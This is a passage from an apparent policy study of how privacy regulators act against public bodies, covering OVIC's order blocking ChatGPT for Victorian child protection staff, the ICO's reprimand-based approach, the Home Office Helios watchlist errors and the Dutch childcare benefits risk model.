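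Anyone whose interests a Victorian notice affects has 28 days to ask the state tribunal to review it. Ignoring a notice is an offence, though departments appear to be immune from prosecution. British law is stronger because the ICO can fine a public body, even a ministry, for ignoring its order. The ICO must state what the body did wrong and give its reasons, and the body can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, normally without having to comply in the meantime. Australia's federal regulator has only just begun to use such notices alongside its older determinations. OAIC (2026) announced its first notice on 3 December.

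### A court report written with ChatGPT

The Victorian child protection case is a rare example of a regulator ordering a government department to block generative AI. The account below comes from OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, which reprints the notice and the department's reply.

Around September 2023, a worker at the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court about a young child. The child's parents faced charges relating to sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child from their care under interim orders and needed the report to decide what should happen in the longer term.

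One passage recorded that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage counted the same doll as a strength of the family, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The department itself concluded that the wording described the adults too favourably and understated the danger to the child.

A team manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week after it went to court, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers noticed the strange language and weak risk assessment and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department withdrew the report, filed a new one, and told the people affected and OVIC. The errors did not change any decision about the child, but the manager's check, the safeguard that AI policies most often rely on, had failed. The lawyer caught the problem partly because of the strange language, so a better-written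 report with the same mistake might have got through.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. Neither the department nor OVIC could check this directly, because ChatGPT keeps conversations in the user's own account and the employer's logs record only that someone visited the site. OVIC decided on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names and other details. Colleagues said the worker had typed in clients' names when showing them the tool. The passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT were also full of names, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed them all and put them back.

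### How far the use had spread

The department reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found signs of ChatGPT in the documents of 100. The signs included American spelling, glowing descriptions of parents and sentences that made no sense. The count is rough because the reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from a chatbot or from a careless caseworker, and the method would miss anyone who edited the output well. The reviewers thought that none of the other documents could have distorted the assessment of risk as badly as the court report. OVIC agreed after reading nine of them.

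Nearly 900 employees across the department, almost 13 per cent of its workforce, opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. In April 2024 the chief information officer emailed them to ask what they used it for, and ten replied.

OVIC ruled against the department rather than the worker, much as the Finnish regulator had held police headquarters responsible for a unit's use of Clearview AI. It found that the department had breached two of Victoria's privacy principles. Principle 3.1 requires reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, and principle 4.1 requires reasonable steps to protect it from misuse and unauthorised disclosure. The department pointed to its acceptable use of technology policy, its online privacy training and the public service code of conduct, and said that the worker had broken several of its rules. OVIC replied that staff could not be expected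 to work out from general rules how to use a new kind of tool. Only managers had attended sessions that covered the risks of generative AI.

When OVIC considered an order, the department had already issued guidance telling staff not to put client information into public chatbots. OVIC thought the guidance's content was mostly sound but ordered a block anyway, because the department still could not see what staff typed and because the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone". The department already had the means to block websites, but OVIC found no evidence that it had used them against any AI tool.

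### The six actions

OVIC served the notice on 3 September 2024. It required the department to take these steps:

| Action | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Direct child protection staff not to use web-based AI text tools in their work | 17 September 2024, later extended to 24 September |
| Block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly | In place by 5 November 2024 and kept until 5 November 2026 |
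| Scan regularly for similar new tools, so that it can block them too | Same two years |
| Stop child protection staff using Microsoft 365 Copilot | Same two years |
| Notify OVIC as it completes each of the steps above, and explain how | On completion |
| Report to OVIC on how well the measures are working | March and September in both 2025 and 2026 |

The order is well designed in some ways. A fixed list of tools would soon have gone out of date, so OVIC added a duty to look for new ones. The written direction covers workers who use their own phones, which a block on the department's network cannot reach. But OVIC left out AI features built into common search engines. The order covers only child protection work, although the nearly 900 visitors to ChatGPT came from across a department that also deals with housing and disability.

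The department could ask OVIC to lift any of the technical measures early, but its evidence of better controls would have to meet what OVIC called the highest standards. It seems right to put this burden on the department, which wanted the tools and was best placed to show that they were safe.

The department's secretary, Peta McCannon, accepted both breaches and promised all reasonable efforts to meet the deadlines. She also called the case an isolated incident and wrote that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. OVIC had found staff doing this, and it took the unusual step of contradicting her in its published summary. A department that agrees to an order but disputes the reason for it needs closer monitoring.

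### What happened to the block

In October 2024 an opposition member of parliament, Georgie Crozier, asked whether the department had complied. According to the Parliament of Victoria's official record, *Child protection* (2024), the children's minister, Lizzie Blandthorn, replied that the department was "acting on the recommendations of OVIC", and that the secretary had advised her that it was implementing them. The steps she called recommendations were binding orders. She answered three weeks before the blocks were due, so her reply does not show that the department ever switched them on.

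There is even less public evidence about what happened later. OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) covers the year in which the department's first progress report fell due, but it describes only the investigation and the notice, not any progress. OVIC last updated its web page on the case in September 2024, and the page still had no follow-up in August 2026. The department may have sent all four reports on time, but these records do not show whether the block worked or how often staff tried to get round it.

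OVIC does publish follow-up on other matters. In the same annual report, it lists what organisations changed after an audit of how they vet new staff. It also names departments that answer freedom-of-information requests late, including this one. OVIC recorded 81 late cases against the department for the first half of 2025, and the department took an average of 335 days to decide them. A request to the department for the four progress reports could therefore take a long time.

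The department's duty to keep the blocks in place ended on 5 November 2026. Lifting them even a month early would have required strong evidence, but the notice let the duty expire without any proof that the department's controls had improved. The department may have kept the blocks by choice, and the two privacy principles still bind it, but OVIC would probably have to find another serious breach before it could order new ones. The final progress report was due two months before the expiry, which gave OVIC a chance to press for something permanent. In future, OVIC could keep such orders in force until the body proves that they are no longer needed.

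OVIC now also addresses this kind of misuse through general guidance. *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), updated in June, applies to every public body covered by the state's privacy law. It advises bodies to keep personal information out of public AI tools and not to use the tools for assessments or decisions that may have consequences for people. In one example, which is close to the child protection case, an employee lets a chatbot assess whether a prisoner should get parole, and a supervisor catches the faulty reasoning. OVIC expects bodies to report to it when staff put personal information into these tools.

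This guidance is much broader than the order was, but it is only advice. It recommends risk assessments, policies and training, and does not call for blocking websites. OVIC decided in 2024 that such measures were not enough for child protection. Unless the department has kept its block, child protection staff are again under the kind of control that OVIC found inadequate, though with clearer rules.

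The case did influence practice elsewhere. In DFFH's *Funded organisations and data security*, the department tells the outside organisations it pays to deliver services not to enter client information or case notes into public AI tools. A block on the department's own computers would not stop staff at those organisations from using such tools.

OVIC has since moved away from formal orders. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner, Sean Morrison, told the state parliament's Integrity and Oversight Committee that OVIC now makes more use of preliminary inquiries, in which a body admits a problem and fixes it without a full investigation. According to the transcript of the hearing, *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies* (2026), he said an investigation can take six months or a year and tie up much of a small office, "when, in the end, all we want is agency compliance". He expected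 the 2025-26 figures to show nearly twice as many regulatory actions.

Ayres and Braithwaite would approve of starting with persuasion, and handling more cases is a real gain, but less is published about each one. OVIC usually describes a preliminary inquiry in a few paragraphs without naming the body, as it did in the annual report with a community service organisation that had failed to protect its clients' data from a ransomware attack. Its report of about 34 pages on ChatGPT gave every other department a detailed account of which controls had failed and why. For a new technology, it is worth occasionally spending six months on an investigation to produce a report like that.

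### Orders over government AI in Europe

European regulators have issued orders against much larger systems, which ministries had planned and paid for. In June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission ruled on the Department of Social Protection's use of facial matching to register people for the Public Services Card. The software turns each applicant's photograph into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates to catch people who register twice. The Commission found that the department had not identified a valid legal basis for this, had told applicants too little about it, and had left required details out of its impact assessment. It fined the department and gave it nine months to identify a valid legal basis or stop using biometric data in registration.

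The department could comply by getting a proper law passed instead of turning the software off, because the Commission did not decide that facial matching for the card was wrong in principle. The nine months would have ended in March 2026, unless an appeal suspended the order. The department had also resisted a 2019 order over the card, and did not settle its appeal until December 2021.

In April 2024 the Greek data protection authority ruled on two systems in camps for asylum seekers. Centaur combines cameras and drones with software that analyses movement and raises alarms, and Hyperion controls entry and exit with cards and fingerprints. In 2022 civil society groups had asked the authority to look into them. The authority found that the Ministry of Migration and Asylum had not done adequate impact assessments and had not cooperated fully with the investigation. It fined the ministry and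 gave it three months to comply with the law.

This ruling came late for the people in the camps, who had lived under the systems since before the investigation began. They were also poorly placed to complain, because they depended on the same ministry for their asylum claims. A regulator that acted only on individual complaints would probably never have opened this case.

In December 2024 France's regulator, the CNIL, served a formal notice on the interior ministry to bring police use of video analysis software in criminal investigations within the law. The software lets an officer search hours of footage for, say, a red car or a person with a rucksack, and it can also recognise faces. The news site Disclose had reported in November 2023 that the police had used one such product, made by the Israeli company BriefCam, for years without declaring it to the CNIL. The CNIL's inspectors found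 one case in which officers had used facial recognition unlawfully. The notice is not itself a penalty, and the CNIL can close the case if the ministry complies.

None of the three regulators ordered a system off outright, whereas OVIC did so with chatbots for child protection staff. Each let the ministry keep its software if it fixed the legal basis or the paperwork. That is proportionate when the defect really is in the paperwork. But a ministry can comply fully with such an order while people go through the same cameras and the same matching as before, so anyone assessing what an order achieved needs to check whether the system changed as well as whether the ministry complied.

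In Britain, the ICO served a notice on the Metropolitan Police in October 2026 over its use of Auror, a platform shops use to report crime.

### How an order can be undone

A government that loses to a regulator can change the law. In January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor ordered Europol to delete data about people with no established link to crime. National police forces had sent Europol huge datasets, and it had kept them without working out who they were about. The Supervisor had already admonished Europol over this in 2020. The 2022 order gave Europol a year to deal with the data it already held. Europol would have six months to sort each new dataset, and would then have to delete whatever it had not sorted.

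Before the year was up, the EU's member states and parliament amended the law that governs Europol. The new rules took effect in June 2022. They gave Europol more time to sort data and let it keep using datasets it had received before the change, which greatly weakened the order. They also let Europol use personal data in research projects, including to develop algorithms. The Supervisor asked the EU's General Court to annul the provisions that applied to the old data. In September 2023 the court dismissed the case as inadmissible because the Supervisor was not directly affected in the way required to bring such a case.

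The Supervisor's objection was strong, because if legislators can legalise a breach after the regulator has ruled on it, a police agency has reason to hold on to data and wait. But elected legislators had openly debated how long Europol could keep data, and it is their job to decide this. Applying the new rules retroactively is harder to defend than extending the time limits, because it rewarded Europol for keeping data unlawfully.

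Courts can also strike an order down. After riots at the G20 summit in Hamburg in July 2017, the city's police collected a vast number of photographs and videos, including material from the public and from public transport cameras. They used software to make templates of the faces so that they could search for suspects, though most of the people pictured had done nothing wrong. In December 2018 Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, ordered the police to delete the templates. He argued that no law specifically allowed the police to process so many people's faces this way, and that the general provisions they relied on were too vague.

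Hamburg's administrative court overturned the order in October 2019. It held that the general provisions could cover the database, and that Caspar should have identified specific breaches in how the police used it instead of rejecting its legal basis. In 2026 Austria's regulator accepted an argument much like Caspar's, ruling that a general power to compare identification data did not cover face searches. The Hamburg judgment is not binding in Austria, but it shows how such a ruling could fare on appeal. Regulators would be safer if they included both arguments in a single order. If a court then rejected the wider claim, specific breaches, such as keeping bystanders' faces too long, could still support the order.

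The Hamburg police deleted the templates in May 2020, saying they no longer needed them for their investigations. By then they had been able to search the faces for more than two years, including about seventeen months after the commissioner ordered them to stop.

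## Reprimands and fines against public bodies

A regulator can reprimand a public body for past breaches or, in some countries, fine it, whereas a compliance notice governs what the body does next. In June 2022 the ICO began a two-year trial of mostly reprimanding public bodies and fining them only for the worst breaches, and it has since made the policy permanent. The change had little to do with AI, but the policy now largely determines what a British department or police force faces when its use of AI breaks the law.

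### Who pays a fine

In an open letter reported by Local Government Lawyer, John Edwards, then Information Commissioner, gave two reasons for fining public bodies less. The fines do not affect shareholders or individual directors, and the people whose data a body has mishandled "get punished twice" when the fine shrinks its budget.

These arguments fit some public bodies better than others, as officials told the ICO for its *Post-implementation review* (2024). One public body said that a fine would stop it investing in a victim support group. The Department for Work and Pensions said that a fine would not directly affect its services, because it has to pay everyone entitled to benefits and would have to find the money somewhere. Officials in the devolved administrations pointed out that their fines go to the Treasury in London and do not come back, whereas a fine on a Whitehall department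 stays within the same government. The public therefore pays twice when the ICO fines a council or a hospital, but hardly at all when it fines a big ministry. By the same logic, a fine would hardly affect the ministry's finances, so it would have to deter through bad publicity.

Much of the case for fines came from data protection officers, the staff who advise public bodies on the law. Several said that without the threat of a fine it was harder to win resources or keep colleagues interested. One officer saw the logic of not fining public authorities but told the ICO that "you've undermined that we're all accountable". Another had avoided publicising the policy at work, because staff were more careful when they feared a fine. An officer who worked with the police said that senior people now thought data protection easier and less important. Another wanted consequences for forces that ignored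 expert advice about new technology.

Research on companies partly supports these officers. The ICO's economists accepted that fines are an established deterrent, and cited a study in which fines on some polluters improved compliance among other polluters. They found few studies of penalties in the public sector, all of them American. Parliament had also chosen to allow fines on public authorities, though the GDPR did not require it to.

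### How the trial worked

In the trial, the ICO reduced fines across the whole public sector and gave extra attention to central government, mainly through a network of chief operating officers from 11 departments. Edwards spoke at their meetings, and his staff surveyed them on how they would avoid mistakes that had earned others a reprimand. Councils, hospitals and police forces got the lower fines but little of the extra attention.

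The ICO issued 77 reprimands during the trial, 60 of them to public bodies. In the previous two years, which overlapped with the pandemic, it had issued 39 to public bodies. It also counted four fines on public bodies, totalling £1.2 million, and estimated that without the policy the total could have reached £23.2 million. Seven cases account for most of the difference:

| Public body | What went wrong | Fine the ICO might have imposed | What it did |
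|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | A company used a database of learning records for commercial purposes | £10.03 million | Reprimand |
| Police Service of Northern Ireland | A spreadsheet disclosed staff details | £5.6 million | Fine of £750,000 |
| Hackney council | Hackers reached and encrypted 440,000 files | £1.35 million | Reprimand |
| Electoral Commission | A hacker accessed data on about 44 million people | £1 million (estimate) | Reprimand |
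| Tavistock and Portman NHS trust | A group email revealed sensitive data | £784,800 | Fine of £78,400 |
| Ministry of Defence | An email disclosed the addresses of Afghans eligible for relocation | £700,000 | Fine of £350,000 |
| Cabinet Office | It published the addresses of people on the honours list | £500,000 | Fine of £50,000 |

The headline comparison includes three cases from after the trial ended in June 2024. The ICO fined the Northern Ireland police that October, and it reprimanded Hackney and the Electoral Commission. Excluding these cases leaves three fines totalling £478,400, where the ICO might have charged about £15.3 million. The larger amounts were proposed fines, which the bodies could have argued down. With or without the three cases, the ICO gave up about 95 per cent or more of the money.

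The £10 million fine that Edwards spared the Department for Education makes up more than 40 per cent of the £23.2 million. Gambling companies had used school pupils' learning records to check customers' ages, according to ITPro's news report *ICO*. Edwards spared the department partly because it had made all the changes he required. The case was much like the reuse of myki travel data in Victoria, since nobody had told the pupils that their records would be used for this purpose.

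Most of the other cases were about leaks, hackers and unapproved apps. The case most like a faulty automated system was NHS Blood and Transplant's release of development code into a live system. The ICO considered a fine of about £750,000 but issued a reprimand instead. The trial is therefore only indirect evidence of how a public body would respond to a penalty for misusing AI. Eight of the reprimands are more relevant because they concerned inaccurate data in healthcare and criminal justice, where a wrong record can lead to a wrong decision.

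Edwards had promised to use enforcement notices and warnings more as he used fines less, but the ICO issued few notices or warnings. It attributed this partly to the kinds of case it received. As a result, it used its mildest measures often, fines rarely, and little in between. The ICO also did not define the "egregious" breach that would still lead to a fine, and it took 18 months to give an example. In the meantime, some bodies believed that the ICO had stopped fining the public sector altogether, and some raised the policy early in discussions about their own breaches.

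### Whether reprimands worked

The ICO got its best results in central government. In a survey of 22 data protection officers in Whitehall and the devolved administrations, ten said their organisation had introduced or improved procedures because of the policy. Seven had changed nothing, and five had made changes for other reasons. After the ICO reprimanded the Department for Work and Pensions for failing to black out personal details, seven of ten departments surveyed had changed their own procedures. The Ministry of Defence said a reprimand over its backlog of people's requests for their own data had helped it find the resources to clear the backlog.

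The ICO had also promised to state the fine that a case would have attracted. One officer found this useful because managers who had not worried about a possible fine could now see an amount. Stating the figure takes little effort, and the ICO could do it in every reprimand.

Evidence that reprimands change the bodies that receive them is weaker. One body received its reprimand two years after the breach, when it had already fixed nearly everything the reprimand covered. The Department for Work and Pensions said it would have responded to its own breach in the same way whatever the ICO's policy. Reprimands seem to work better as warnings to other bodies than as corrections to the recipient, but other bodies have to know about them, and awareness outside central government was patchy. Between April 2023 and August 2024 the ICO's most-viewed reprimand, to a primary school, had 2,790 page views,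 and one to Nottinghamshire Police had 345. Press coverage reaches far more people than the ICO's website, but several officers said the press rarely covered reprimands.

The ICO had cut fines to almost nothing for most public bodies, so meeting the deterrence condition set out earlier depended almost entirely on damage to their reputation. In the invented example given there, a regulator with no fines had to penalise more than 40 per cent of breaches. During the trial, public bodies reported about 10,000 breaches, and the ICO reprimanded them 60 times. Many reported breaches are trivial, but even without those the share reprimanded would be far below 40 per cent.

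Complaints were even less likely to lead to action. Of the 18,885 complaints about the public sector that the ICO handled between July 2022 and December 2023, five led to an investigation and none to regulatory action, according to its *Post-implementation review annexes* (2024). The numbers were about as low in the 18 months before the trial, so the trial did not cause this.

The ICO's own economists reviewed the trial. They had not designed or run it, but they worked for the regulator whose policy they were judging. They had few baseline figures from before June 2022 and relied mostly on what officials told them, and those officials knew that the ICO regulated them. Support for the policy among the surveyed officers fell from 93 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2024, but different people answered and the groups were small, so the fall may mean little. Nobody measured whether the public's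 data was safer. The ICO concluded that the trial was neither a straightforward success nor a failure. That conclusion is fair for central government but generous for other public bodies.

### The final policy, and bias

Edwards (2024) announced in *Statement on the public sector approach* that he would keep the policy and consult on its limits. The final version, published on 11 November 2025, covers the bodies that the *Data Protection Act 2018* classes as public authorities. This excludes charities and parish councils, although a fine might hurt their services just as much. The policy also lists what can make a breach egregious: harm or potential harm to people, intent or serious negligence, and similar past breaches.

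The examples of harm include "actual or potential discrimination or bias arising from automated decision-making". On paper, this is an important step for government AI, because the word "potential" means the ICO does not have to find a person who lost a benefit or a job to a biased system. It still has to find a breach of data protection law and needs evidence of the bias, which usually means someone must have tested the system.

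Within weeks, the discovery of bias in the Police National Database's search software tested the policy. The ICO had not announced a fine by March 2026. It may not regard the software as automated decision-making, because officers choose among its suggestions. In that case, the new example would not cover the many government systems that leave the final decision to a person.

The ICO also takes a body's public status into account at three of the five steps it uses to calculate a fine, and again at the end, when it can reduce the total further. Each reduction may be reasonable, but together they make it hard for a department to predict the fine it would face for a biased system.

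Edwards defended the policy in the ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025). He argued that a regulator has other ways to put pressure on government, such as talking to senior officials, involving select committees or going to Parliament, and that these "often deliver more than fines". This is close to Braithwaite's networked escalation. One success he cited was that almost half of Scottish councils now answered at least 90 per cent of people's requests for their own data properly, though more than half still fell short of that.

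### "Collapse in enforcement activity"

Ten days after the ICO published the final policy, 73 campaign groups, academics and practitioners wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asking the committee to investigate the ICO. In the letter, the Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner's Performance* (2025), they described a "collapse in enforcement activity" and argued that organisations were diverting resources away from compliance because they knew the ICO would not pursue them.

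The letter followed the ICO's decision not to investigate the Ministry of Defence formally over a 2022 leak, which did not involve AI. The leak exposed data on Afghans, many of whom had worked for the British government. Research submitted to a parliamentary committee suggested that at least 49 people had died as a result, according to The Record's *UK privacy regulator has seen 'collapse in enforcement activity,' rights coalition says*. The ICO called the leak a "one-off occurrence" that did not reflect a wider culture of breaking the rules. It is hard to describe the leak as a one-off because the ministry had already exposed Afghans' email addresses in 2021, a breach for which the ICO fined it £350,000. Documents that the BBC obtained under freedom-of-information law also listed 49 separate data breaches at the ministry in four years.

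The signatories took their main figures from the ICO's own review. After the trial began, public bodies reported 11 per cent more breaches per quarter. Complaints about these bodies rose by 8 per cent overall, by 21 per cent in the justice sector and by 12 per cent in health. The signatories called this a "strong correlation" between weak enforcement and a surge in breaches.

The figures show that breach reports and complaints rose after the policy changed, but they are weak evidence that the policy caused the rise. According to the ICO's annexes, the rise in breach reports was statistically significant but the rise in complaints was not. Both series vary a lot from month to month. A breach report may also describe a hacking attack that the body could not have prevented, and an organisation that becomes more honest reports more breaches. Comparing the figures with breach reports from companies,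 which the policy did not cover, would have been a better test, but neither the ICO nor the signatories made that comparison.

In the second year of the trial, schools, health bodies and councils each reported 26 per cent more breaches than in the year before the trial. Central government reported 9 per cent fewer, 200 against 220. The ICO had given its extra help to central government, so the difference could mean that engagement works and lighter penalties alone do not. But the Crown Prosecution Service may account for the whole fall. It reported 37 breaches in 2021, 21 in 2022, one in 2023 and none in the first half of 2024. A regulator ought to find out whether the department's handling of data improved dramatically or it now reports fewer of its mistakes.

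The critics have better evidence that the ICO was doing less. One signatory, the Cambridge law professor David Erdos, examined the ICO's annual report in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). He found that the share of reported breaches leading to an investigation had fallen from 6 to 3 per cent, while the share of complaints that received no response within 90 days had risen from 15.2 to 70 per cent. The Record reported that the ICO investigated more than 99 per cent of ransomware incidents in 2019 and 2020, but 87 of 1,253 in 2023. These figures show that an organisation with a serious breach now has much less reason to expect the ICO to investigate, though they do not prove that people's data became less safe. They also cover companies, so the public sector policy cannot be the only cause.

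### The border watchlist

The Home Office case of November 2026 shows how the policy applies to a large automated system. Edwards had resigned by then, according to Jenner & Block's *The ICO at a Crossroads*, and the new Information Commission had taken over, but the Commission still chose a reprimand. The account below comes from the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026).

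On 2 October 2024 the Home Office switched its border officers to Helios, a new platform for the watchlist records they use when deciding whether to let someone through. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. Helios draws on records that only their owners can change, and the Home Office had not set up a way to report errors to those owners. It had also told staff, presumably to protect privacy, not to include personal information when they reported an inaccuracy, which made it virtually impossible to work out whose record was wrong and get it corrected.

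In the first ten days, staff kept emailing correction requests to the old team, which received 87 but could no longer change the records. The Home Office later admitted that other staff may not have reported errors because they did not know how. It introduced a temporary reporting system on 25 October 2025, nearly 13 months after the launch. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Some of these reports were probably a backlog from the first year, but the total still suggests that the 87 emails covered only a small share of the errors.

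The ICO published its reprimand on 25 November 2026, almost 26 months after Helios went live. It found that the Home Office had breached the duty to keep personal data accurate and had failed to put proper measures in place before the launch. In its summary, the ICO said that errors led to people "being wrongly detained for additional border checks", but it found only that this could have happened. It did not say how many travellers were affected. A family held at an airport would most want to know whether they were wrongly detained, and the reprimand neither establishes this nor compensates them.

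Data protection law addressed the right problem here, because its accuracy rule is meant to prevent watchlist entries that are wrong and that nobody can correct. The remedy is less satisfactory. The Home Office built its temporary system more than a year before the reprimand. The ICO's investigation may have prompted this, but the announcement does not establish that it did. The permanent system is not yet in place. The ICO insisted that it must correct errors without delay, but the ICO cannot enforce that or set a deadline through a reprimand.

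The ICO could have issued an enforcement notice to the Home Office. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a month earlier the ICO had issued the Metropolitan Police with both an enforcement notice and a reprimand over Auror. It justified the milder outcome for the Home Office by pointing to the steps the department had already taken. Those steps are a reasonable argument against a fine, which would have corrected no records and would have moved money within government, but a poor one against an enforcement notice, which could have set a deadline for a working correction system that the Home Office was already obliged to provide.

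The case also arguably met all the tests for an egregious breach. The faulty database could have harmed travellers, the Home Office launched it without an obvious safeguard, and the department had a record of earlier breaches. The ICO had reprimanded the department after a contractor put videos of victims of the Windrush scandal, in which Britain wrongly detained and deported Caribbean immigrants, on her personal YouTube account. The ICO had also served it with an enforcement notice in 2024. Because the ICO did not fine the Home Office in this case, it is unclear how serious a fault in a government database must be to lead to a fine.

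In November 2025 the Open Rights Group and 18 other organisations asked the ICO to investigate another Home Office system, the electronic visas that migrants use to prove their status. Five months later the ICO had not decided whether to open an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data watchdog accused of dragging feet on eVisa investigation* (2026).

### What other countries do

Britain's restraint is common in Europe. By the ICO's count, 37 per cent of the European countries that apply the GDPR do not let their regulators fine public bodies, 33 per cent limit the fines and 27 per cent treat public bodies like companies. Austria, Belgium, Finland and Spain do not allow the fines. Ireland caps them at €1 million, Greece at €10 million and Lithuania at €60,000. Italy, Norway, Portugal and the Netherlands have no special limit, and the Dutch regulator has fined the country's tax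 administration over a welfare scandal. The ICO's comparison relies partly on a law firm's 2019 guide, so some of the limits may have changed. The differences between countries help explain why the Finnish police got a reprimand for using Clearview AI and the Swedish police got a fine.

Regulators fine public bodies where they have the power to. By 2023 regulators in 24 countries had fined public and educational bodies 191 times, totalling more than €24 million. The largest fine, €4.3 million, went to Portugal's statistics institute over the 2021 census. The institute had not told people that questions about religion and health were voluntary, and it had not carried out an impact assessment.

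The most common reason for these European fines, in 38 per cent of cases, was the lack of a proper legal basis for using the data. In the British trial, the most common reason for a reprimand was disclosing data to the wrong person. Misuse of AI by a police force or ministry often looks more like the European cases, in which a body deliberately used data it had no right to use. Britain's experience of reprimands may therefore be a poor guide to how well they would work against misuse of AI, because a minister is more likely to defend a system they believe in than an official is to defend an email sent to the wrong list.

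A few countries penalise individuals, which addresses Edwards's point about directors. Bosnia and Herzegovina fines the employee and the responsible manager instead of the institution, though the minimum for a manager is only about £440. South Korea removes officials who intentionally leak personal information and cause serious further harm, even for a first offence. Neither rule would easily have applied to the Helios failure, which came from poor planning by many people. Fear of personal penalties could also make staff less willing to report mistakes.

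### Whether governments respond to penalties

The ICO's evidence on this is mostly self-reported by officials. American environmental law provides better evidence because public and private owners run the same kinds of plant under the same rules, and inspectors can compare their emissions and tap water.

Konisky and Teodoro use politics to explain why public bodies break the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act more often than firms and are penalised less. A public utility has to raise the money to comply from voters or customers, and it has more reason than a firm to fight a regulator through political channels. This seems to support Edwards, since penalties designed for firms might not work on governments.

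Earnhart and Jacobson, who also studied American environmental enforcement, found that public facilities responded to it more strongly than private ones did. The two results are compatible because one is about how often bodies break the rules and the other is about how much they improve when the regulator acts. As an invented example, suppose private plants break a rule ten times a year and public plants fifteen times, and a round of enforcement cuts these figures to nine and eleven. The public plants have improved four times as much but still break the rule more often.

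This might happen for several reasons. A public body that has rarely faced a penalty probably still has easy problems to fix, which a firm under regular pressure would have fixed years ago. A rare penalty also attracts more attention. And it can help managers who already wanted to comply get the money to do so, as the Ministry of Defence found with its backlog. If this is right, regulators have partly caused the poor record of public bodies by going easy on them, so that record is a bad reason for more leniency.

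This reasoning only partly applies to privacy and AI. An inspector can measure emissions and find a breach without the operator's help, whereas even the department using a risk score may not notice that it is biased. A small town's water utility also has far less political power than the Home Office. The utility can copy a private plant that has solved the same problem, but no private company runs a border watchlist for the Home Office to learn from. The American results are therefore a better guide to councils, schools and NHS trusts than to ministries or national police forces.

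Those local bodies are also the ones whose users would lose most from a fine, which puts the ICO in a difficult position. It could instead issue enforcement notices, which bind a public body without taking money from its services.

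## Harms that information law reaches late or not at all: two welfare scandals

An enforcement notice protects people only if it comes in time and addresses the cause of the harm. In the Netherlands and Australia, welfare offices demanded money from many thousands of people who did not owe it or owed far less. In both countries the information regulator was examining the office's use of data while the demands continued, but it did not stop them.

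### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents claim childcare benefit from the tax administration's benefits office, which pays in advance and checks later. For years the office read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill, or could not find a document, might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Some households owed tens of thousands of euros.

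From 2013 the office used a machine-learning risk model to help choose which applications to check. Each month the model scored applications on dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, and staff examined the 100 highest-scoring ones by hand. According to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), a fining decision by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The office used this indicator from March 2016 or earlier until October 2018. Foreign nationality did not trigger a check by itself, but combined with other indicators it could push an application into the top 100.

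Nationality had some relevance, because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. But the office could have used an indicator for that condition. The regulator described one that would show whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or another foreigner with a valid residence permit. The indicator the office chose counted against foreigners who were entitled to the benefit.

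The office also used nationality outside the model. Staff searching for organised fraud routinely checked claimants' nationalities, including the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. After a fraud tip in 2014, they asked for data on all 6,074 claimants with Ghanaian nationality. The office kept Dutch citizens' second nationalities in its database until June 2020, although a second nationality does not affect a Dutch citizen's eligibility.

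| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2012 | The regulator advises the government to stop recording second nationalities without need |
| April 2017 | The regulator receives a tip about the benefits office's use of nationality |
| July 2017 | The head of the tax administration tells the regulator that the office holds no such data on Dutch claimants and does not select people for checks by nationality |
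| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman reports that the office treated 232 families too harshly |
| September 2018 | The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws start reporting on the affair |
| April 2019 | The benefits office admits that its answers to the regulator were wrong or incomplete |
| October 2019 | The Council of State, the highest administrative court, abandons the all-or-nothing reading |
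| July 2020 | The regulator publishes its findings |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary committee condemns the treatment of parents, and the government promises victims €30,000 each |
| January 2021 | The government resigns |
| November 2021 | The regulator fines the finance minister €2.75 million |

The false answers delayed the regulator by 21 months. In July 2019 it asked for more information, extended the deadline three times at the tax administration's request, and then had to issue a formal demand. Its findings came 39 months after the tip, and the fine came 16 months after that. The office had removed nationality from the model before the findings came, possibly because of the regulator's questions.

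The regulator ruled that all three uses of nationality were unlawful, and that the risk model and the fraud searches were also discriminatory. It put those two in a higher penalty band because of the discrimination. It fined the minister €1 million for each, plus €750,000 for keeping the second nationalities. The minister disputed none of it. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, admitted that "this fine cannot turn back all that", according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

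Parents got their money back because lawyers kept bringing cases, two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists published what the tax office had hidden. When the Council of State changed its position, the tax office lost its legal excuse for demanding full repayment from parents, and the parliamentary hearings made compensation politically unavoidable. The regulator's findings probably added to the pressure, but the offer of €30,000 came 11 months before the regulator issued its fine.

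Even a much faster regulator would have solved only part of the problem. The model and the fraud searches affected which parents the office examined, but the all-or-nothing rule determined what happened to them afterwards. That rule would still have bankrupted parents if the office had ignored nationality and chosen whom to examine more fairly.

### The blacklist

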